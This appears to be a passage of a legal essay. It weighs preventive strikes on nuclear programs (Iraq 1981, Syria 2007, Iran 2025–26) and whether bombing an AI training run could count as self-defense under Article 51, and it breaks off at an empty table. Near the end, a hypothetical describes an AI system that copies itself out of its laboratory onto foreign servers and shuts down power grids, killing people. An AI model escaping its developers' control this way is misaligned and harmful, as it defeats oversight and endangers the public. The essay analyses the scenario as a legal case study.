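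Most lawyers agreed with the Council, but the American scholar Anthony D'Amato defended the raid using the minority reading of Article 2(4), which exempts quick raids of this kind.

### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria, an NPT member, had almost finished building a reactor there with North Korean help. It had not declared the site to the IAEA and insisted afterward that the building was an ordinary military installation. The agency eventually concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

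Israel did not admit to striking the Syrian reactor, so it offered no legal justification. Until March 2018 its military censor let Israeli journalists report Israel's role only by citing foreign sources. Christine Gray, a leading scholar of the law on the use of force, had suggested that Israel kept quiet because it doubted its own legal case. Officials who spoke in 2018 said instead that they had wanted to let President Bashar al-Assad deny losing a reactor, so that he would not feel bound to retaliate. They still did not say why the strike was legal.

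Other governments said little about Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. The Security Council did not debate it, and most Arab governments kept silent. Lederman (2012), in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, described a "virtual silence" and asked other lawyers whether that account was accurate. One official who objected was Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. According to *ElBaradei*, a news report on his Newsweek interview, he accused Israel of breaking the rules on unilateral force and said he could have dealt with the matter in 24 hours if he had received the evidence before the bombing.

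Lawyers disagree about whether this silence affected the law. A customary rule requires *opinio juris*, the acceptance of a practice as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has concluded that silence can be evidence of this acceptance if the silent states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Chachko thinks governments' silence about the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor might mean that some are willing to accept self-defense in a case that extreme. The reactor was secret, military and close to Israel, whereas Iraq's Osirak reactor was declared, distant and French-built. Israel's claim that it was taking its last chance to stop an existential threat was therefore more plausible in 2007. But she warns against concluding from the silence that any government had accepted the strike as self-defense.

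In *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), Kevin Jon Heller answered that the strike has no legal weight because governments do not have to rebut a legal claim that nobody has made. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ refused to attribute to states legal views they had not advanced, and Israel had advanced none. Heller added that Israel may have thought the strike unlawful and carried it out anyway. Chachko replied that the strike itself may have called for a reaction, since the Commission's commentary refers to any practice that harms the interests of the silent state. She also pointed out that Heller was speculating about other governments' motives as much as she was.

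Heller's argument is more convincing. Syria, whose interests suffered most, kept quiet about the reactor because it had been hiding it. The Non-Aligned Movement had rejected preemptive self-defense in 2005, and it is hard to believe that its members changed their position two years later to accommodate Israel. At their 2012 summit, they belatedly condemned the 2007 strike as a flagrant violation of the UN Charter.

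### Iran, June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked more than a hundred targets in Iran. *Iran* (2025), a briefing by the independent organization Security Council Report, lists nuclear facilities, missile factories and air defenses among the targets. Israel also killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and some hit homes and a hospital complex. On June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. Iran reported 935 deaths, all civilians by its count, and Israel had reported 24 by June 17.

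The IAEA's position on Iran was very different from its position on Iraq. In May, its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had never credibly explained nuclear material and activities at three undeclared sites, which the agency linked to a secret program that had lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12, the day before the Israeli attack, the agency's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly twenty years. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and eleven members abstained, according to the German broadcaster DW. A few days earlier, the IAEA had also verified that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the enrichment work is done by the time it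 reaches 60.

None of this showed that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi told CNN after the attack that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move to a nuclear weapon, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported. The American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one. Iran and the United States were also negotiating, with a sixth round of talks due in Oman on June 15.

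Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out the case for attacking Iran in a letter that Israel's UN ambassador circulated as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*. Sa'ar wrote that Iran's nuclear and missile programs posed an "existential and imminent threat", that further missile and proxy attacks were imminent, and that diplomacy had failed. He recalled the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in April and October 2024. He described the operation as part of an "ongoing armed conflict" and called it the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He did not cite Article 51 of the UN Charter.

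Sa'ar wrote of the last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, not to stop an attack. The difference matters legally, and Lubell had criticized the last-window test for leaving room for this kind of argument.

The United States did invoke Article 51. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, Dorothy Shea, its acting ambassador, claimed collective self-defense of Israel. She did not describe any attack as imminent, but wrote that the threat had to be considered in light of more than four decades of Iranian attacks, and that the American strikes "occurred because peaceful measures were exhausted". Kirkpatrick had applied the same test against Israel in 1981. But Israel had attacked two days before the next round of talks, and at its first meeting the Council heard the objection that peaceful measures had not been exhausted.

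Iran answered three days later in its UN mission's *Letter dated 30 June 2025*. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, argued that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack, and he relied on Resolution 487. He overstated the law when he wrote that the ICJ had consistently ruled out force against potential future threats, since the Court has never directly decided that. He also wrote that the IAEA's latest report did not substantiate any breach of safeguards, although the agency's board had found one.

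**How governments and UN bodies reacted.** Algeria, Pakistan and Russia condemned the Israeli attack in the Council on June 13. China also condemned it, as did the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, though none of those three is friendly with Iran. The G7 leaders, meeting in Canada, affirmed on June 16 that Israel had a right to defend itself and blamed Iran for regional instability. France and Britain insisted that Iran must never have nuclear weapons but, like most other Council members, called for restraint and diplomacy. Grossi told the Council that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

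The Council adopted no resolution on the strikes. After the American bombing, Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft calling for an immediate ceasefire, but it never came to a vote, and the United States could have vetoed it. Because of the American veto, Iravani's request that the Council condemn both attackers also had no chance.

### Whether Iran was about to attack

Most international lawyers who wrote about the June strikes on Iran considered them unlawful. Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading, one of the first to do so, called them "almost certainly illegal", according to Middle East Eye's *Israel's attack on Iran amounts to crime of aggression, scholars say*. A group of scholars also judged them unlawful in a petition on the German law blog Völkerrechtsblog, mainly because nobody had produced evidence that Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, had decided to attack Israel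 with one.

Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, saw a closer case. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he wrote that a state may act before it is attacked only if the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, the enemy is able to attack, and the state is at its last chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and needs Security Council authorization.

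Schmitt then considered how Israel might meet each condition:

- **Intent.** Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for a quarter of a century while moving toward a weapon that could achieve it. If they did not mean it, he argued, the side that makes the threats should bear the risk of a misunderstanding.
- **Capability.** Iran had no nuclear weapon. But it could assemble one in secret and store it deep underground, so it may be reasonable to count a capability that Iran was likely to acquire soon.
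- **Last opportunity.** Once a finished weapon was underground, Israel would probably be too late. Yet the talks had not ended, and the IAEA's finding would have brought the matter before the Security Council.

He concluded that lawyers could make a respectable argument on either side, and that Israel's case required "a somewhat liberal interpretation" of every condition. That is a large concession, because each generous reading adds to the doubt left by the others. Israel has to predict both that Iran would get the weapon and that it would use it, and an Iranian attack is less certain because it depends on both predictions.

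In Just Security's *Indefensible*, Adil Haque found it unreasonable to infer that Iran intended a nuclear attack on Israel. He argued that Iran's rulers want above all to survive, and that such an attack would end in Iran's destruction because Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none. He also argued that hateful speeches do not prove a plan, since otherwise many first strikes would have been justified during the Cold War. He regarded the missile attacks of 2024 as unlawful reprisals for particular Israeli operations, which made them poor evidence of what Iran would do next. Schmitt gives Israel more latitude because a mistake could be fatal. Haque's reply is stronger on the evidence public at the time, but Israel, which bears the burden of proof, may have unreleased intelligence.

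The last-window argument has another weakness. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, Israeli scholars who defended the operation on other grounds, observed in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* that its timing also reflected military convenience. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October, and Iran had not yet repaired them. Even O'Meara, who defends the last-window test, would not accept a closing window of that kind as reason enough to strike.

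### Whether the war had already begun

Cohen and Shany conceded that a strike against a threat that was not yet imminent would probably be unlawful. They argued that Israel did not need to show imminence because it had been at war with Iran since at least October 2023. Iran had surrounded Israel with armed groups it supported, including Hezbollah and the Houthis, and some of them were still firing rockets. Iran and Israel had struck each other directly in April and October 2024, and Iranian generals were threatening a third attack. On this view, the June operation escalated an existing war, and Israel did not have to justify each new attack under Article 51.

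They still held that a state must keep its force necessary and proportionate throughout a war. They found proportionality harder to satisfy, since Israel had answered a declining level of rocket fire with a massive air campaign. But they argued that a state already defending itself may take account of a sharp rise in the danger, such as an enemy nearing a nuclear weapon. They also rejected the objection that bombing would not end the nuclear program, noting that Poland had the right to defend itself in 1939 although it was certain to lose.

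Haque objected that the argument confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. An armed conflict can persist through long lulls so that civilians and prisoners keep their protection, but it gives neither side permission to use force. If it did, Iran could lawfully have attacked Israel on June 11. Even if the Houthis' rockets counted as an armed attack by Iran, Israel had bombed enrichment plants, not Iran's supply lines to the Houthis.

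Schmitt agreed with part of each view. He was certain that Israel and Iran were already at war, and he thought it unworkable to assess every operation separately. But he would require a new assessment of necessity and proportionality when the fighting changes character after a relative lull, as it did when Israel turned to the nuclear sites. Dinstein, who also took a more permissive view than most of when an attack begins, had held that a state at war in self-defense may fight until it has crushed its enemy. Cohen and Shany disagree with him but think that governments have tended to act as if he were right.

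### Enrichment plants and scientists as targets

Under the law of armed conflict, each target in Iran also had to be a military objective. Missile factories and air defenses clearly were, but the status of a nuclear site depends on its function. Federica D'Alessandra, in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, distinguishes facilities that serve purely civilian purposes, which nobody may attack, from those Iran was using to produce a nuclear weapon.

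Uranium enriched to 60 percent has little civilian use, which supports the view that the plants were military objectives. But Iran had apparently not decided to build a weapon, so Israel would have to rely on the plants' purpose, meaning Iran's intended future use of them. Iran's intentions are therefore disputed here too, though Israel has less to prove, because a military objective need not contribute to an imminent attack.

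Additional Protocol I gives special protection to nuclear power stations but does not mention enrichment plants, and none of the three states is a party. The UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025) repeats the IAEA's position that any military attack on nuclear facilities is a violation, but the IAEA General Conference resolutions that Iran cited cover only facilities devoted to peaceful purposes. Radiation levels outside Natanz and Isfahan stayed normal.

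It is harder to judge whether the scientists were lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Schmitt left open whether the scientists had done so, because that depends on what each of them was doing. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats weapons research and design as too remote from the fighting to count in most cases. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this could hold for people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

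On the Red Cross view, an attack on a weapons laboratory might lawfully kill a civilian physicist as incidental harm, but Israel could not lawfully single him out and kill him at home. A scientist who belonged to Iran's armed forces would not have that protection. Israel said it was targeting people involved in the effort to get nuclear weapons, but that does not establish whether any of them was a soldier or took a direct part in the fighting.

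### Iran, from February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again while talks were still under way. Iran retaliated against Israel and other states in the region. Israel called its strikes "preventive", according to Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026). Most states reject the doctrine of preventive self-defense.

The American government used more conventional terms. On March 10, ten days after the war began, it reported to the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense and in collective self-defense of Israel, as *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) describes. In its legal case of April 21, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* reproduces, it argued that the operation was the latest round of an armed conflict that had never ended, and cited letters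 it had sent to the Council since 2021.

Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, went further than Cohen and Shany. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Laws of war* (2026), he said that a state has no duty to keep reassessing necessity and proportionality during an armed conflict. He added that the strikes would meet both requirements anyway because of the scale and continued nature of the threat. This second argument still does not rest on an attack that Iran was about to make.

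The claim that the war was ongoing had a better factual basis in 2026 than in 2025, since the parties had fought openly for twelve days the previous summer. But about eight months had passed since then, and on Schmitt's approach a major campaign after such a lull would need a new justification. The United States also could hardly rely on the conflict as a reason to strike again if its own strikes of June 2025, which had widened that conflict, were unlawful.

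Milanovic told Middle East Eye that the new strikes were "clearly illegal". More than a hundred international law experts agreed in an open letter (Globeistan, *Over 100 international law experts warn*) and found no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. A minority disagreed. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, criticized an "echo chamber" among academics and defended the operation as lawful. The Jewish People Policy Institute, an Israeli think tank, made a similar case in *Yes, Israel's war with Iran is legal*, arguing that Israel was responding to decades of proxy war and to direct missile attacks.

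### Whether softer reactions have changed the law

| Strike | Justification offered | Reaction of states and UN bodies | Verdict of most scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Self-defense against a future nuclear threat | Unanimous condemnation in Resolution 487 | Unlawful |
| Syria, 2007 | None, even after Israel's admission in 2018 | Near-silence; the Non-Aligned Movement condemned it in 2012 | No precedent for a new right |
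| Iran, June 2025 | Israel: imminent threat, last window, ongoing conflict. United States: collective self-defense | Council divided and adopted no resolution; Arab states condemned Israel; the G7 affirmed its right to defend itself | Unlawful, with a minority calling it arguable or lawful |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Israel: prevention. United States: self-defense and an ongoing conflict | The UN Secretary-General condemned the strikes and Iran's retaliation; some Western governments were mild or supportive, others called the war illegal | Unlawful, with a minority calling it lawful |

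The Arms Control Law blog post *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (2013) contrasted the general condemnation of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq with what looked like general acquiescence to its 2007 strike on Syria. Later events have partly borne this out, as no later strike has met with anything like Resolution 487, in which the Security Council condemned the 1981 attack. Cohen and Shany suggested in 2026 that the mild or even supportive response of some Western states reflected a general dissatisfaction with the ban on force. A critique of their position, Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, called the war against Iran one of aggression and said that a consensus of international law experts shared this view.

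Reactions to these strikes have softened, but there are explanations other than a new legal rule. One is that the targets were different. The IAEA had vouched for Iraq, whereas Syria had hidden its reactor and Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement. Another is the position of the United States, which voted to condemn the raid on Osirak in 1981 but bombed Fordow itself in 2025. Because the United States could veto any resolution condemning its own strike, the Council's failure to act in 2025 is weak evidence of what the other members thought of the law.

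Even the more sympathetic governments affirmed only that Israel may defend itself, which nobody disputes as a general principle, but did not say that a state may bomb another to keep it from acquiring a weapon. The attackers were also cautious. Apart from Israel's use of the word "preventive" in 2026, they mostly claimed that a threat was imminent, that peaceful means had run out or that a war was already under way. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends its conduct by appealing to the rule's own exceptions.

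Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, the highest kind of rule in international law. All states, or an overwhelming majority of them, would therefore have to accept any new exception. Silence and expressions of "understanding" from a few allies fall far short of that, especially given the Non-Aligned Movement's opposition.

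Gill accepts that other governments sometimes tolerate force that they would not call lawful. His examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the strike on Al-Kibar. He argues that in each case a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. He doubts that the 2025 campaign against Iran qualifies, because talks were continuing when it began and Israel and the United States went well beyond what they needed to set back the nuclear program. A government that met both conditions might escape condemnation, but it would still have broken the law.

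## Whether building a dangerous AI system could count as an imminent armed attack

Israel and the United States defended their strikes on nuclear sites by citing the danger of nuclear weapons, whose effects are well understood, and most lawyers still found the strikes unlawful. A government that bombs a data center to stop a training run has a harder case, because the model does not exist yet, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, and its developer may intend it for ordinary commercial use. To claim self-defense, the government must show that building the model is itself an armed attack or makes one imminent.

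### The argument that stopping it is self-defense

Dan Hendrycks, one of the three men who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), answered its critics in September 2025 in an essay with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. The argument of Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm the others. Its AI scientists and engineers would invent missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than any rival could answer them, and it might even become able to disarm a nuclear power.
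2. Its rivals cannot trust its assurances. Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
3. The time for stopping it is limited. The likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Soon after a recursion began, a small lead could become an unbeatable one.
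4. Stopping it is therefore self-defense. Analysts at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for total dominance, and that the saboteur is trying to keep some balance of power.

They conclude that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and the Charter does not use the phrase "act of war". The essay is about strategy and cites no legal rule. One passage would even weaken the legal defense of a strike, because it states that states would sabotage a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". A lawyer defending the strike would instead have to argue that the armed attack is the force the rival is expected to use once it has superintelligence, and that this attack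 is imminent because the training run is the last chance to prevent it (the last-window test).

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, just as opinion changed on nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that governments now see AI training as normal and legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, whereas MAIM would require them to see large training runs as acts of war. Both sides thus agree about current opinion, which matters because customary law depends on what governments accept now.

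### Whether a capability can be an attack

*Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute summary of a 2024 book chapter by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, which rules out self-defense. The conclusion carries extra weight because Corn and Jensen, two American professors of national security law, were looking for lawful ways to sabotage Chinese AI and accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. But they were writing about China's AI effort as a whole, and "extremely unlikely" leaves room for an exceptional project.

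Their main reason is that lawyers identify an armed attack by its scale and effects. The *Nicaragua* judgment introduced this test, and governments have since applied it to cyber operations. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, a 2024 survey of national positions, collects their examples. New Zealand says an armed attack could be a cyber operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and kills people. Singapore gives the example of a long outage of its critical infrastructure. France would include an operation that paralyzed whole sectors of the economy. The Netherlands cautions that governments have not agreed on whether operations that cause no deaths or physical damage can count. All these examples involve harm to another country, but a training run has no effect abroad while it lasts.

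Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that state practice indicates that planting software with attack capabilities in a foreign network is not a use of force until the software does harm, though it may be an unlawful threat. Not everyone accepts his general view that sending forces abroad is not a use of force unless they do damage. But if he is right about planted software, merely training a model at home is even harder to call a use of force.

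Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that superintelligence differs from other capabilities. A state can tolerate a neighbor with a stronger army because it can still inflict serious losses on an invader, but it could do nothing against a rival able to disarm it at will. If so, by the time the state had a right to defend itself, it would no longer be able to. This argument extends Rosalyn Higgins's case for anticipatory self-defense from the attack itself to acquiring the means of attack. The same could have been argued in 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons and no other could respond in kind. The Charter came into force that October, and it contains no exception for such a monopoly.

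It is also uncertain whether superintelligence would disarm anyone. IAPS notes that a nuclear power can isolate its command networks from outside connections, and that an attempt to block its missile launchers with tiny drones would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might survive. Wildeford and Delaney add that no country may ever gain a large lead, since rivals could steal the finished model. For these reasons, IAPS is not certain that China would even *expect* to be nearly powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, and its researcher Oscar Delaney puts the chance that it would at about 70 percent.

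### Whether anyone intends to attack

An attack that is merely possible gives no right to use force. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, doubts that the law allows any anticipatory self-defense. If it does, he argues, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to respond except by force. France reserves a right to act against a cyberattack that is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner", but rejects preventive self-defense. The African Union's 55 members call anticipatory self-defense in cyberspace controversial and favor a narrow reading of Article 51. Even Australia, which takes one of the broadest views, requires that the attacker be "clearly committed to launching an armed attack".

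Australia's reason for its broad view of imminence would help a state worried about AI. A devastating cyberattack might take a split second to launch, so a victim that had to wait until the last moment would have no time to defend itself. This is a good argument for acting early against an enemy who has decided to attack, but it doesn't show that anyone building a dangerous AI system has made that decision.

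Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a government with no hostile plan today may form one once nobody can resist it. IAPS finds it hard to imagine a promise made now that would bind a state that had escaped ordinary international pressure. One idea is to build a rule into the AI system itself, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would stop anyone from building a successor without the same rule. IAPS doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

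So the distrust is reasonable, but it is not evidence of an attack. IAPS also gives reasons why a dominant state might leave its rivals alone, such as the trade it would lose and the risk that some of their nuclear missiles still worked. A government that bombs the data center has to predict several steps. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that the training run will lead to superintelligence, 70 percent sure that the lead would then be decisive, and 70 percent sure that the rival would then use it to attack. It is then only about 34 percent sure of an attack, far below the 80 percent that Lubell suggested for a nuclear attack.

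Distrust would also justify too many attacks. Corn and Jensen describe technological dominance as a key component of American national security policy. If seeking dominance in AI were an armed attack, other countries could lawfully bomb American data centers today.

### Whether lawful research can be part of an attack

No treaty forbids states from training large models. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise. It would be odd if a state could lawfully build a weapon but its neighbor could lawfully treat that as an attack.

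However, a lawful act can be part of an imminent attack. Loading troops onto ships in one's own harbor is lawful, for example, but it is part of an imminent attack if the troops have orders to invade. Similarly, a lawful training run could be a step in an attack if the developer's government had decided on one, so the question is again one of intent.

Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls the existing rules myopic because they deal only with starting and fighting wars, although designers of military AI make choices in peacetime that shape how soldiers later fight. His criticism supports new rules for developers, but it does not help a government justify attacking one under the present rules.

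### Whether force is the only way left

Even if an attack were coming, necessity would be hard to show, because the state would first have to try or rule out several peaceful measures. It could demand inspections, impose sanctions, protect its own nuclear command network or offer a joint slowdown. IAPS thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American data centers, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

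Hendrycks and Khoja's own timetable makes it harder to claim that talks are hopeless. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it, but that would also leave plenty of time to negotiate. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to strike before the recursion started, when it had the least evidence that anything dangerous was coming.

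Their proposal partly answers this by starting with talks, verification and mild sabotage, and reserving harsher measures for a rival who ignores all of these and fortifies its data centers. They argue that such a rival would have confirmed its "belligerent intentions". A refusal to talk would support a claim that peaceful means had failed. But fortification is poor evidence of hostility, because anyone whom foreign governments had threatened to bomb would do the same.

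### When the danger is that nobody is in control

Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that a recursion could produce a system its developer cannot control. They think even allies would be justified in grave concern, because humans would supervise very little of the work and the result could threaten every country. This version of the argument applies even if no government is hostile, but it raises the question of whether an attack that nobody intends can be an armed attack.

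Most scholars who have written about the ban on force think a state breaks it only if it intends to use force against the state it hits. A stricter version would require the state to hit the specific target it intended. A looser version would require only an intention to use force against anybody, so a missile meant for one country that landed in another would break the ban, but a missile launched by a malfunction would not.

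Buchan rejects all three. When American aircraft using an outdated map bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China held NATO responsible "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the Charter. Defenders of the intent requirement reply that China never expressly invoked Article 2(4). Buchan's better evidence is that none of the many recent government statements on cyber operations requires intention or negligence. Australia and New Zealand both count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

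He would replace intention with causation. A state causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the state's act and a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen it. Suppose a state sends a surveillance drone over its neighbor and a storm brings it down on a village. The state has used force if the forecast had predicted the storm, but not if the storm was unforeseeable.

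One of Buchan's examples comes close to a loss of control. A state sends software into a foreign network to copy data, but the software adapts to what it finds there and, on its own, deletes data or shuts the network down. Buchan thinks that states should not release systems whose behavior they cannot predict with reasonable confidence, and that if they do, they should be held responsible for the harm because it was foreseeable. On this view, a government that had ignored repeated warnings about its own AI system could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

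Self-defense requires an armed attack. In International Law Studies' volume *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston argues that the definition of an armed attack has no element of fault or intention, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system started the violence, or whether either was mistaken. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a gradual shift in focus from intentions to effects, which AI reinforces because it is so hard to find a state of mind behind a machine's decision.

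The ICJ's judgments don't entirely fit this view. In *Oil Platforms* the Court gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had laid a particular mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. In *Nicaragua* it hesitated to classify some border incursions as armed attacks partly because it knew little about their motives. Johnston and Buchan may have the better argument about how the law is developing, but a government that relied on it would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

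Even if they are right, they have removed only one obstacle. Both address systems that do violence after a state uses them, whereas a model in training has harmed no one. Without a hostile plan, the government also lacks the usual evidence that an attack is coming. It would have to prove from technical evidence that the system will escape and then do damage comparable to a military attack, and AI researchers disagree about both points.

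A disaster is also different from an attack. No government called the fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 an armed attack, although it crossed many borders and the Soviet Union had built and run the reactor. Buchan writes that armed force requires a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with his surveillance drone example. A research model that ran out of control might resemble Chernobyl more than a missile strike. Other legal doctrines address grave dangers that nobody intends, and they suit this argument better than Article 51 does.

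### Private laboratories

In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. IAPS treats each country as a single actor to simplify its analysis, but a government claiming self-defense has to show either that the state it bombs is responsible for the attack or that a private company can commit an armed attack.

Whatever a state's armed forces or intelligence agencies do counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their orders. A state is therefore responsible for a model that its army trains in the army's own data center. A company's conduct normally counts only if the company is exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its control. A government does not control a company merely by buying its products, taxing it or giving it a building permit. Control is more likely if the government financed a training run, chose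 its purpose and directed the work.

Lawyers and governments disagree about whether private groups can commit armed attacks by themselves. As *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* recounts, the ICJ has twice suggested they cannot, and Brazil agrees. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought they can. France also says they cannot, but it invoked self-defense against the Islamic State in Syria, explaining that the group was a "quasi-State".

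Governments that claim self-defense against a non-state group need a further argument, because the group is on the territory of a state that has not attacked anyone. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, examines the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which she notes is controversial. Under this doctrine, the victim state may use force on the host state's territory without its consent if the host state will not or cannot deal with the threat. The doctrine applies only if the group has already carried out an armed attack, so a government could not use it to show that a company's training run is one.

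States have mostly invoked the "unwilling or unable" doctrine where the host government agreed that the terrorists on its territory were criminals but was unable or reluctant to act against them. A government that refuses to shut down an AI laboratory is also unwilling, but usually because it sees nothing wrong with the laboratory. If the doctrine covered this case too, any state could declare a foreign company's business dangerous and bomb the company if its home government disagreed.

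The doctrine would also limit what the attacker could hit. Roscini explains that a state using force against a private group must not attack the host state's infrastructure, even its military infrastructure, unless the group also uses it. The attacker could strike the data center and perhaps the substation that powers it, but not the host's air defenses. If those defenses are modern, bombers might not be able to reach the data center without attacking them.

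### Comparison with a nuclear program

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But the case for self-defense is stronger against a nuclear program than against building a dangerous AI system on nearly every point, so the comparison helps their argument less than it seems to.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear weapons program | Large AI project |
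|---|---|---|
| Nature of the product | A weapon | A model with many civilian uses and perhaps military ones |
| Existing legal ban | The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons | No treaty forbids a state to train a model |
| Inspections | The IAEA visits declared sites and reports breaches | No worldwide agency inspects data centers |
| Visible milestones | A reactor, enrichment to 60 or 90 percent, a test explosion | The size of the data center is visible, but what the model can do is not |
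| Evidence of purpose | Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses | The same chips and data serve ordinary products |

The most important difference between a nuclear program and an AI project is the product. A finished Iranian bomb would clearly have been a weapon, though Iran might not have used it. With AI, a government has to establish that the model will be a weapon, because the same model may write software, design drugs and find weaknesses in a foreign power grid.

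A legal ban does not by itself permit anyone to enforce it by military force, but it does settle which activity is forbidden. Wildeford and Delaney note that for states outside the official nuclear powers, building a nuclear weapon is a fairly clear red line. AI has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line, but IAPS calls it fuzzy and continuous, since researchers hand over their work to AI systems bit by bit. A rival could also enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single run seemed worth going to war over.

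The lack of inspections hurts both the attacker and the target. No neutral body can report that an AI project is harmless, as the IAEA did for Iraq's fuel in 1981, or find a breach, as its board did for Iran in 2025. The attacker would have to rely on its own intelligence, which might be accurate about the number of chips and the researchers' hopes without showing what the finished model could do.

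The argument for striking early is in one respect stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A finished nuclear weapon has to be stored and carried to its target, so the victim may get another chance to stop it. A developer can copy a finished model to many places in hours, so the training run may be the last opportunity to stop it with a few bombs. Israel made a similar argument about Iraq's reactor, but it did not persuade the Security Council. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns about the 2026 war on Iran that "every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available". Rivals of the countries with the most data centers could also use a precedent for attacking data centers.

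### Three cases

**A military project with stated hostile plans.** Two nuclear powers are in a bitter dispute. One country's army is training a model to find the other's missile submarines and cut their communications, and that country's president has promised on television to use the model to force a surrender. The threatened country's spies then obtain a copy of an order to attack as soon as the training ends, in three weeks.

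**A commercial training run.** A company trains a general-purpose model that it intends to sell. Its founder predicts that the model will lead to superintelligence within two years. The government is one of its customers, and relations with the rival power are poor but peaceful.

**A system escaping control.** The company's next system has copied itself out of the laboratory to rented servers in several countries. It is shutting down power grids abroad, and people are dying. Nobody ordered this, and the company can't stop it.

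| Case | If an attack must have begun | If an imminent attack suffices | If a grave emerging threat suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
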